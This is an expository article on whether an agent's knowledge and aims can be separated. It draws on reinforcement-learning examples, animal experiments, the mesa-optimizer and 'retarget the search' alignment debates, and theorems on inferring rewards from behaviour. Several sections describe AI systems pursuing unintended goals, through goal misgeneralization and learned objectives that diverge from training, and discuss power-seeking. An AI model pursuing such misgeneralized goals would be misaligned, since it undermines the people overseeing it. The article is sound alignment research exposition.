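# Separable world models and objectives versus entangled end-to-end policies

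## Knowledge, aims and three ways they can be separate

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. To choose well, it needs knowledge of how the world responds to its actions, and an aim, which is a standard for ranking outcomes. Engineers sometimes build the two as separate components. A world model predicts how the world changes, in particular after each possible action, and a reward function defines the task by giving a number to each state or step. Other agents are end-to-end policies, in which one neural network is trained as a whole, from observation to action, with no part reserved for knowledge or aims. It is unclear whether anyone could find the aim inside such a network, let alone replace it and keep the competence. This question is also open for agents with components labelled as a world model and a reward function.

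The idea that knowledge and aims are different kinds of thing is much older than computing. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that reason discovers facts, including which means lead to which ends, while the impulse to act comes from passion, his word for desires and emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* explains his argument that learning that one thing causes another does not motivate someone who cares about neither. Hume therefore wrote in his *Treatise*, reproduced by Hume Texts Online, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a related claim about machines, which he called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence, by which he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, could in principle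 be combined with almost any final goal. He allowed exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory for complicated motives. He did not rest the thesis on Hume, since a strong enough standing desire could override any motivation that beliefs produce. If he is right, making a machine more capable does not by itself give it good aims. But the thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes that a possible combination may be hard to build. It also leaves open whether anyone can remove an existing agent's aim without also removing its knowledge.

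### A corridor with food and water

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions and illustrates them with a short corridor. This section uses a variant of that corridor.

An agent moves along a row of five squares. Food is at the left end, water is at the right end, and the three empty squares between them are A, B and C, from left to right. The agent starts in B. Its state is the square it occupies. In each empty square it has two actions, left and right. A transition is the move from one state to the next that an action produces, so going left from B leads to A. Reaching the food gives a reward of 10, reaching the water gives 5, and every other step gives nothing. The trip ends when the agent reaches either end. A policy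 is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, such as "always go left".

Later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its worth for each step of delay. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there under a given policy. From B, the policy "always go left" reaches the food on its second step, so B has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, whereas under "always go right" it has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The Q-function assigns such a total to an action in a state: take this action now, then follow the policy. For the best policy in a corridor without chance events, the Q-function satisfies

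Q(s, a) = r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state it leads to, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Once a trip has ended, no further reward can follow, so the last term is zero. Working backwards from the two ends gives these numbers:

| Cell and action | Q-value, food worth 10 | Q-value, food worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A, left | 10 | 0 |
| A, right | 8.1 | 4.05 |
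| B, left | 9 | 3.65 |
| B, right | 7.29 | 4.5 |
| C, left | 8.1 | 4.05 |
| C, right | 5 | 5 |

As long as the food is good, moving left is better even from C, which is next to the water, because food three steps away is still worth 8.1. This result depends on the discount. At a discount of 0, the agent considers only the next reward, as Murphy points out for his own corridor, so an agent in B would have no reason to prefer either direction. At a discount of 1, delay doesn't reduce the value of a reward, so a detour scores as well as the direct route.

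Suppose two agents behave identically in this corridor, both walking left from B. The map agent is model-based, which means it stores the transitions and a table of rewards and calculates Q-values when it needs them. The value agent is model-free. It stores only the six numbers in the middle column, which it learned by trial and error, and in each cell it takes the action with the larger number.

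Then the food spoils, and its reward falls to 0. The map agent changes one entry in its reward table, recomputes, gets 4.5 for right against 3.65 for left, and walks to the water on its next trip. The value agent has no entry for food to change, and its value for going left from B is still 9, so it goes left. Suppose it keeps learning under favorable conditions, with each step fully replacing the old number and ties going to the right. Its first trip ends at the spoiled food and corrects only one number, the 10 for going left from A. On the second trip it goes left again, turns round in front of the food, and moves back and forth between the cells for eighteen steps before reaching the water, which was two steps from where it started. The third trip begins with one more false start, and the fourth is the first to go directly to the water.

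Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the general reason. When something changes locally in the world, a model usually needs only a local correction, but stored values depend on everything that comes later, so the damage spreads. In the corridor one reward changed and five of the six Q-values changed with it. The map agent pays for its flexibility in computation. A standard planning method, value iteration, has to sweep over all states again and again, and the work in each sweep grows with the square of their number, while the value agent merely looks up an answer. (Some designs fall between the two, among them successor features, which store predictions of what the agent will encounter instead of what it will earn.)

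With both rewards set to zero, the map agent illustrates Hume's point. Its map is still perfect, but all its Q-values are 0, so nothing favours one direction over the other.

### Spoiling the food for real

In a reward-replacement test, researchers change only the reward and see whether the agent pursues the new one competently. Psychologists have long run a version of this test on animals, called outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever food in one group and to the free food in the other. In a later test where the lever delivered nothing, the rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed the lever less than the other group did. Since both groups had acquired an aversion to one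 of the foods, a general loss of appetite does not explain the difference.

The lever has to be empty during the test because, if food kept coming, a rat that worked like the value agent could learn on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. Without food there is nothing to relearn from, so a drop in pressing has to come from combining the rat's existing knowledge that the lever produces this food with its new dislike of the food. Psychologists call behaviour that adjusts in this way goal-directed, and behaviour that does not, habit. Rats show both. In a 2023 experiment, *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had come to avoid sucrose pellets behaved like the value agent. They pressed as much as other rats did while the lever was empty, and pressed less only once the pellets arrived again.

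An agent that has a map can still fail the test if the new reward never reaches the part of it that uses the map. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose and then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. In the test without sucrose, the rats immediately performed the action closest to the reward less often. They cut back on the earlier action only if they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness and discovered that they now disliked it. For that earlier action, the injection alone had apparently not updated the rat's equivalent of the reward table. A tester therefore has to rule out this kind of failure before concluding that an agent that persists with its old behaviour lacks a map.

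Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat this capacity for recombination as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. They argue that goals combine flexibly with knowledge of the world and with one another. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Finished behaviours combine less well. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows the best route to a large cheese via a small blue one, and the best route via a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the large cheese, past both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route, which an agent that stores only routes cannot do.

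Their paper also contains a warning for anyone designing a reward-replacement test. Reward numbers are meaningful only because they express a preference among policies. Doubling both rewards in the corridor, to 20 and 10, changes every entry that matters in the reward table but leaves the agent's aim the same. A test therefore needs a new reward that ranks policies differently from the old one. A table of this kind also cannot express every aim. Abel and Ho recount a 2021 proof, by Abel and other colleagues, that some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable correspond to no reward function that depends only on the current state.

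### Separate in what sense?

Knowledge and aims are separate in design when they sit in different named parts of the system. The map agent meets this condition. The value agent does not, because its 9 for going left from B combines how far away the food is with how much it is worth, and nobody can recover either from the 9 alone. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) observe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that the designers of a model-based agent know where its model is because they decide where to put it. They add that some model-free networks seem to form internal maps that nobody put there, so a system with no part labelled as a model may still have one.

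The presence of a label also proves less than it seems to. A map agent might find the food on its first walk, go left from then on, and draw its map along the way. Its map and reward table would still be different parts, but the map would cover only the route to the food. If the agent had found the water first, it would have mapped the other half of the corridor instead. When the food spoils, the agent can recompute its route promptly, but its map doesn't include the water. Its knowledge and aims are separate only in design. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, raises the same worry on a larger scale, because its separate parts learn together in the service of one reward.

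First, that agent lacks separation in content, which means that what the knowledge part has learned does not depend on the aim it was trained for. Some researchers doubt that minds ever have this separation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the orthogonality thesis because it assumes an absolute separation of intelligence from values, whereas what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This objection does not refute Bostrom, who was describing possible agents and not the ones that evolution produced, but it is much more plausible as a claim about content. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) goes further and proposes that the way an agent divides the world into states already reflects its goals, because it distinguishes what is relevant to them from what is not. In the corridor, for example, an agent that only ever seeks the food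 could treat A, B and C as a single place, "not there yet", and do no worse until somebody rewarded it for waiting in B.

Separation in content can also hold on its own. An agent might consist of a single list with an entry for each cell, where the entry for B is "left leads to A, right leads to C, go left." Its designers copied the facts from a floor plan, so the facts would be the same in an agent built to fetch water. But the list contains only the instructions that an aim once produced, not the aim itself, and the agent doesn't use the facts when it moves. If the food spoils, there is no entry for the aim that could be corrected. Somebody could overwrite all three instructions by hand, but that would give the agent a new skill rather than redirect the one it had.

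Separation under intervention requires that someone can change the aim while knowledge and skill stay intact, or the reverse. The original map agent has it in both directions, since its owner can also edit the transitions to block the passage between B and C without changing the agent's liking for food and water. A reward-replacement test looks for this kind of separation and does not establish the other two. For example, the value agent could be given a switch with two settings, hungry and thirsty, and trained under both, with food rewarded in one and water in the other. It would then store twelve numbers and be what researchers call goal-conditioned, because it receives its goal as an input. When the switch is flipped from hungry to thirsty, the agent immediately turns round and walks straight to the water, though no part of it holds a map and every number in its table depends on the rewards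 it trained with. It can switch only between goals it has practised, so if it is offered a reward for waiting in B, neither setting will produce the right behaviour.

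## Retargetable search: the claim that a trained agent's goal could be replaced

In the corridor, the switch from hungry to thirsty redirected the value agent only because it had practised both goals. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, hope to redirect a trained network to goals it has not practised. They think training may produce networks that plan, much as the map agent does, and that an engineer with good enough tools could replace such a network's goal while preserving its skill.

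### Networks that search for themselves

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. Training fits this definition, since it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. Most trained networks probably do not, but a network that predicted the results of several plans and chose the best would. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. It ranks plans by its mesa-objective, whereas the training process that produced it ranked networks by the base objective.

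The map agent is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because its designer wrote the search by hand. The value agent is neither, because looking up the larger of two stored numbers is not a search. Good results alone do not make something an optimizer. In the paper's example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

No programmer writes the mesa-objective, so it can differ from the base objective in ways that did not hurt performance during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In new mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might still go to the doors, or it might navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. Researchers now call this skilful pursuit of the wrong goal "goal misgeneralization". If the agent does search using an explicit objective, someone could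 in principle change that objective from "red object" to "door" without changing how the agent navigates.

But it is not obvious that training would produce a search at all. Tic-tac-toe doesn't need one, since a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to argue that variety favours search. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The training process has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend them on tuning the network's ready-made responses, but then it has to spread them over all N situations. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a search into the network, which then contributes x bits of its own in whatever situation it meets. Training does best with the x that maximizes

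(P − f(x)) / N + x

The paper leaves f open. With P = 100 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x², the results are:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Tuning per situation | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In this model, search adds almost nothing when there are two kinds of situation. With twenty, the best result comes from devoting all the training effort to building the search. The model relies on many admittedly questionable simplifications, including the assumption that the effort needed for search does not depend on the number of kinds of situation. A preference for short programs also favours search, because a general method for finding paths takes less space to describe than every turn of one long maze. A penalty on running time instead favours responses worked out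 in advance during training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps, so it is unlikely to find a search procedure unless a half-built one already helps.

A network can do search without having a removable goal. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. Their definition requires the network to represent its objective explicitly. It does not require that the objective be in one place or that the rest of the network work equally well with a different one, and both are needed to replace the goal.

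### "Just Retarget the Search"

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth built a plan on that stronger claim. He assumes that interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, has become very good. An engineer then looks inside a trained network for the process that searches for plans and for the network's own concept of what it should pursue, such as what its user intends. She rewires the search, or sets its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve what this concept represents.

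Besides the tools, the plan needs two assumptions. One is that training produces a general-purpose search that works on any target it is given. The other is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of mind come to use roughly the same concepts if they learn in the same environment. Wentworth returns to the example of a gas in a box in *The Plan* (2025), an annual update on his research. The molecules collide chaotically, so after a short time even a superintelligence can predict little about them beyond what follows from the gas's energy, volume and number of particles. Any mind that studies gases therefore has reason to form those concepts. It is much less clear that "what the user intends" is a concept of this kind. Wentworth still names retargeting as the plan in that update, but he calls the question of how networks represent their environment wide open.

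Wentworth claims that retargeting would completely eliminate the problem of inner alignment, which is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment, the problem of choosing a good objective, would remain, so he would not want to try the plan on a superintelligence. He also expects the practice to be messier than the outline. The engineer would probably have to compose the target from concepts in the network's internal language, because the network may not already represent it, and to repeat the retargeting during training, before a partly formed search became directed at something else. He adds that a network without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous anyway. This is reassuring only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search, which he suggests as a possibility but does not argue for.

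### Shortcuts that serve only one goal

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the systems people care about will probably not contain a retargetable search. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then its performance depends mostly on which plans it generates, and giving it a new goal does not automatically make it generate good plans for that goal. Wentworth answered that a search need not try every plan. The standard algorithm A* uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining distance, to explore promising routes first. A general method for generating heuristics is to ignore some of the problem's constraints. If one ignores the walls of a maze, for example, the solution is a straight line. The length of that line is a useful estimate for any two points in the maze, so this kind of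 heuristic depends on the environment but not on the goal.

Shah then asked which of two systems Wentworth had in mind. The first calls A* as a subroutine. Other parts of the system choose a useful subgoal, pass it to the search and carry out the result. Changing the subroutine's target would not change the part that chooses the subgoals. The second system is itself an A* search. It plans from its current state using a single goal function, takes the first step of the plan and then plans again. Here the engineer knows where to put the new goal, but the system has only ever searched for one goal, and Shah asked why training would not fill it with shortcuts that serve only that goal.

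One such shortcut would be enough to keep the map agent from being retargeted. Suppose it has walked to the food so often that it no longer considers any plan that begins with a step to the right. This saves time and does no harm as long as the food is good. When the food spoils, the agent's owner sets the food's reward to 0. The reward table and the map are now both correct, but the agent still considers only plans that begin with a step to the left. It therefore walks to the spoiled food, and to an observer the edit seems to have failed.

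Wentworth chose the system with the subroutine, but specified that the search produces many of its own subgoals by calling itself on smaller problems. Shah objected that something must still decide what to search for. He asked why training had not already fixed that part to "reward", if an engineer could replace it with a fixed goal without harming the system's abilities. Wentworth replied that the engineer should replace only the goal of the outermost call and leave the search free to set its own subproblems. This explains how the abilities could survive, but not why training would have left the outermost goal so easy to change. Shah accepted the design as plausible and saw no very strong reason why retargeting should fail on it. He still expected real systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role. By this point the two disagreed mainly about what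 training produces, which only evidence from trained networks can settle.

Mark Xu used the chess program Stockfish to illustrate how changing a system's goal can make it lose its shortcuts. Stockfish's search could be given a new goal, such as maximizing pawns instead of winning, but its rules for judging whether a move is likely to win would no longer help, and it would probably have to recompute its endgame tables. Xu thinks such shortcuts multiply a system's speed, just as a proper sorting algorithm is enormously faster than random shuffling. Others in the thread replied that the dangerous systems will be general ones, whose methods have to work across many tasks, and that a retargeted system could be inefficient and still do well enough. Xu pointed out that humans are general too, yet far better at some tasks than at others. An inefficient retargeted system may also not do well enough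 if competition is fierce, because it would have to compete with systems that kept their original goals and all their shortcuts.

### Human brains, weak tools and vague targets

Shah also asked whether someone with full access to read and edit an adult human's brain could easily retarget that person. He expected not. Wentworth expected that they could, although the result would be quite different from a normal person. Wentworth argued that people take on arbitrary tasks all the time, like a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. This shows that people can plan for many goals. But an employee who accepts a new task has received a new input, rather like the value agent when someone flips its switch, and whatever made the employee willing to accept tasks has not changed.

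The same dispute came up in the comments on the 2025 update of *The Plan*. One commenter argued that a mind's values are spread messily across it, so changing them to something precise may be about as hard as writing a new mind. The commenter's test case was editing a person to solve a hard problem in mathematics, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life there. Another commenter replied that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had quite different goals, and that the resulting plans are not much worse than their usual ones. An edit that started this exercise and never let it stop would therefore redirect a great deal of the person's ability. The commenter claimed this only for short time scales. Over long ones, the rest of the person's habits and principles would have time to reassert themselves. A later reply was somewhat more hopeful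 about lasting edits towards well-defined research problems, though these would lose perhaps nine tenths of the person's full effort.

Shah also objects that retargeting needs nearly complete interpretability, while rival methods benefit from weak tools. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other, and a debater that can prove only which neurons are active might still expose an opponent that is thinking about making pathogens. By contrast, finding half of a search does not let an engineer retarget half of it. Wentworth agreed that the choice of method depends partly on this point. He also does not think current tools are close to sufficient. In an earlier version of *The Plan* (2023), he complained that researchers choose neurons or directions in a network as their units because these are easy to measure, then find that one unit is involved in several unrelated concepts.

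The tools also have less demanding uses. One commenter suggested that engineers who can read a search's target, but not change it, could restart training with different settings until the target is right. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* goes further and argues that reading the world model would be enough. Engineers could then keep the world model, discard everything else and train a new policy on top of it. The essay expects an advanced system to have a single, well-organized world model because many other parts of the system must look things up in it and so need a consistent format. It finds no similar reason for a network's goals and heuristics to be internally orderly. If this is right, a network's knowledge could be easy to separate from the rest even though its aims are not. The argument is theoretical, though, and the essay acknowledges that experiments with editing facts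 in language models have not revealed such an orderly store of knowledge.

Even with perfect tools, the target may be too vague. In *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, the pseudonymous researcher Jozdien (2024) imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat them. The question concerns something that matters, but the soul is a poor concept for it. Similarly, a network learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires. If an engineer points the search at a rough concept of human values, the network may do the right things for a while, but as it learns more, the concept could develop in several directions, and nothing in the edit determines which. Jozdien's remedy is to make retargeting part of every training step, so that the concept sharpens while the network learns to pursue it. This requires the engineers to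 specify the target well themselves. A commenter objected that language models already have detailed knowledge of what people mean, and that a plain instruction can point to it, but conceded that other text can easily disturb a target set this way.

Steven Byrnes, who studies designs for brain-like AI, observed that programmers can build the search themselves, as they do in model-based reinforcement learning, instead of waiting for training to produce one. They would then find a concept in the learned world model and set its value by hand to high, low or neutral. This avoids most of Shah's objections, because the programmers know where the search is and where it gets its values. Finding the right concept is still difficult, since a learned world model has no labels like those on the map agent's squares. Byrnes also asks what happens before the agent has learned the concept, and what happens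 later when it thinks of plans that are borderline cases of the concept. His version is the most credible form of the proposal, but it applies to agents designed with a separate world model and objective, and it doesn't make an end-to-end policy any easier to edit.

### The same word in a theorem

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) use "retargetable" in a different sense in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any procedure that turns a parameter θ, such as a list of rewards, into a decision. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the decision falls in a set of outcomes A. In the simplest version of their definition, the procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is one rearrangement φ of the parameter's entries such that, for every θ in the range considered,

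if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

In the corridor, θ is the pair of rewards for food and water, and φ swaps them. Starting from B, the map agent goes to the food when the rewards are 10 and 5 and to the water when they are 5 and 10, so it meets the definition. The value agent also meets it if its owner trains it from scratch on the swapped rewards, because the "procedure" can include all of training, and nobody has to find a goal inside the finished agent. Turner and Tadepalli use a stronger version of the condition to show that, for most rearrangements of the parameter, many such procedures favour outcomes that keep more options open. Their theorem therefore provides no evidence that a trained network's goal can be replaced.

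### From replaceable goals to orthogonality

Stuart Armstrong (2013) defends a narrower form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence: Arguing the Orthogonality Thesis*. Part of his argument uses agents whose goals can be replaced. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, chooses actions by their expected reward, and its definition still works with a different measure of success. If each level of ability has a design that keeps that ability whichever goal it is given, then every combination of ability and goal is possible.

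The argument is valid, but its premise is hard to satisfy. Stockfish's search could be given a new goal, such as collecting pawns, but the program would do this much less well than it plays to win. A defender of the thesis can reply that new shortcuts could make it good at collecting pawns, though this would require adding knowledge as well as changing the goal.

The premise, like Bostrom's thesis, is about designs that could exist, whereas Wentworth's plan depends on the networks that training produces. One separable design at each level of ability would support orthogonality even if every trained network were entangled. Evidence about real networks therefore mainly helps answer whether engineers can redirect them.

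### Recognizing a retargetable network

A retargetable network should have a compact goal variable, meaning a small set of weights or activations that determines what it pursues. To confirm that a variable has this role, a researcher has to change it and see the agent's behaviour change to match. Being able to read the goal from the activations is not enough, because those activations may only reflect a choice the network made elsewhere. Researchers have looked for goal variables in networks trained on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

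After the edit, the network should pursue the new goal competently, even if it never practised that goal. A useful comparison is a network trained for the new goal from the start. If the edited network does much worse, some of its skill was specific to the old goal, as Shah and Xu expect.

The agent should also have no leftover pull towards the old goal when it conflicts with the new one. This is hard to test because a leftover shortcut can look like such a pull. The map agent that never considers a step to the right walks to the spoiled food even though its reward table gives the food no value. Its owner could find the cause by swapping the food and the water, both in the corridor and on the map. An agent still drawn to the food would now go right, while the agent with the shortcut would go left and reach the water.

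## Why behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from aims

An engineer who can inspect the map agent's internals can find out why it keeps walking to spoiled food. As far as someone watching from outside can see, the agent may still like the food, may not know that it has spoiled, or may plan badly. Theorems from decision theory and machine learning show that there are limits on how well behaviour alone can distinguish such explanations.

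### Betting on rain

In the decision theorist Leonard Savage's framework, a person chooses among acts, and each act yields a payoff in every possible state of the world, such as rain or dry weather. Savage proved that if the person's choices obey certain axioms, they maximize an expected utility,

Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

where f(s) is the payoff of act f in state s, u is the utility of that payoff and p(s) is the probability of the state. The theorem seems to yield exactly one set of probabilities, so that bets would reveal beliefs.

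Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* why behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from aims. If a person gives each state s a probability p(s), we can replace these with any other nonzero probabilities q(s) and multiply all utilities in state s by p(s)/q(s), and every act keeps its expected utility. For example, suppose one person gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values a coin at 1 in any weather. A second person gives rain a probability of 0.25, but values every payoff twice as much as the first person does when it rains (0.5/0.25) and two thirds as much when it is dry (0.5/0.75). Both assign the same expected utility to every bet on the weather, so their choices don't reveal which beliefs and aims each person has.

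| Ticket | Rain 0.5, equal utility scales | Rain 0.25, unequal utility scales |
|---|---|---|
| 6 coins if rain, 3 if dry | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.5 |
| 2 coins if rain, 6 if dry | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 | 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 4 = 4 |

Both people choose the first ticket, and they would choose alike from any other pair of tickets. The same method works for every probability of rain between 0 and 1.

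Baccelli also uses two currencies to explain the problem, following a 1990 paper by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. Suppose a coin buys three tokens when it rains and one token when it is dry. An observer who watches the first person bet with coins, and assumes that a coin always has the same utility, infers that the person's probability of rain is 0.5. An observer who watches the same person bet with tokens, and assumes that a token always has the same utility, infers 0.25.

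Choices determine a person's beliefs uniquely if we assume that a payoff has the same utility in every state. This assumption is often doubtful, since money for a taxi, for example, is worth more in the rain, and no choice between tickets can test it. Savage's axioms exclude a person whose ranking of payoffs changes with the weather, but not the second person in the table, who always prefers more coins to fewer.

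Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, recover the probabilities by also using the preferences people would have under hypothetical probabilities. If both people imagine that rain has a probability of 0.5, the first doesn't mind whether a ticket pays one coin in rain or in dry weather. The second, who values a coin at 2 in rain and 2/3 in dry weather, prefers the ticket that pays in rain, because 0.5 × 2 is more than 0.5 × 2/3. However, an observer can learn these preferences only by asking, not from observed choices. In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* (2017), Baccelli argues that every complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices.

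The later paper shows, however, that under some assumptions choices do reveal a person's probabilities if the person can influence the event or follows certain rules other than maximizing expected utility. Baccelli still finds no solution for someone who maximizes expected utility and cannot influence the weather.

### Inferring rewards from a walk

Agents in the corridor do influence what happens to them, and an observer can watch whole sequences of their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such sequences to infer a reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the field alongside a branch of economics with the same purpose. Both fields usually assume that the agent maximizes its expected reward, perhaps with some random variation. This can work well in practice. One team used data from 110 million Google Maps trips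 to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the team's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Even perfect planning leaves the rewards partly open. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour identifies them only up to a potential, which is a number Φ(s) for each state s. With the corridor's discount, an observer can add

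0.9 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′. Along any route these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best action in each state stays the same.

For example, let Φ be 10 in square A and 0 everywhere else. The new reward function gives 9 for stepping from B to A, −10 for stepping back, 0 for reaching the food and, as before, 5 for reaching the water. A perfect planner walks left from every square under this function, just as it does when the food is worth 10. An observer can't tell whether the planner is rewarded for reaching the food or for arriving in A.

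A second environment can settle this. Suppose somebody shuts a door between A and the food, and the agent knows it. An agent that wants the food turns to the water instead, while one that likes arriving in A goes to A and stays there. Rawat and Rust describe the general result: two sufficiently different environments fix a rational agent's rewards up to a constant. (If the observer knows the rewards instead, similar methods can recover beliefs.)

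### A planner for every reward

People often fail to maximize anything, and they fail in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore drop the assumption of rationality. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, errors and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer is assumed to know how the environment works and what the agent would do in each possible state.

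Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-step proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function. As a result, whatever a helper does when it tries to serve the agent's interests, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

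In the corridor, all of these pairs produce the policy "always go left":

| Planner | Reward function | What the agent is like |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well | Food 10, water 5 | It wants the food and knows how to get it |
| Ignores its reward function and goes left | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing and goes left anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step left, 0 for each step right | It wants to do exactly what it does |
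| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step left, 0 for each step right | It hates going left and always does what it hates |
| Plans well, but for the lowest total reward | Food −10, water −5 | It hates the food and skilfully walks into it |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. Reversing both signs in the first pair gives the last one, and any pair can be reversed in this way.

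When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any pair that fits, a short instruction can generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by adding a reward function that is 0 everywhere. The degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost no length.

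In the corridor, "always go left" is a much shorter program than a map, a reward table and a method of planning, so an observer who prefers the simplest pair would conclude that the map agent has no aims.

How close the degenerate pairs come to being the simplest depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which a single 0 stands for the first pair in the table and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also consider other measures of simplicity. A penalty on running time does not help, because a planner that ignores its reward function runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one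 of them in some states and another in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for humans, the pair most people would find sensible is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds about it. These complications show that the sensible pair is complex, but they don't show that a shorter program would produce the same behaviour. If brains do plan for rewards, a program that does the same might be the shortest. Even then, its advantage over the degenerate pairs would be slight, and it might have none over its own reversal.

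The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An observer who assumes that people underestimate how long their work takes will infer that the student wanted to be on time. Without that assumption, the observer could infer that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. Armstrong and Mindermann hold that no amount of observation can supply such assumptions, and they compare their result to Hume's claim that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must already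 share some of these assumptions.

### More environments, better planners and a look inside

The theorem still holds when we watch the agent in more environments. Doing so helped in the door example only because the agent was rational. A planner that ignores its reward function can return the right behaviour for every environment. Shah and colleagues also require that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but the reversed pair still fits. An agent that hates food and water but skilfully seeks them out turns to the water when the door is shut, just as the map agent does.

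Assuming that the agent plans almost rationally does avoid the theorem, because this is a normative assumption. It excludes planners that ignore their rewards or seek the lowest. It does not exclude the reward function that gives a reward of 1 for each step left, since always going left is the best policy for those rewards. Excluding that function also requires a second environment, in which the door is shut. There, an agent with those rewards would push against the door forever, while the map agent would leave for the water. The second environment would not be enough without the rationality assumption.

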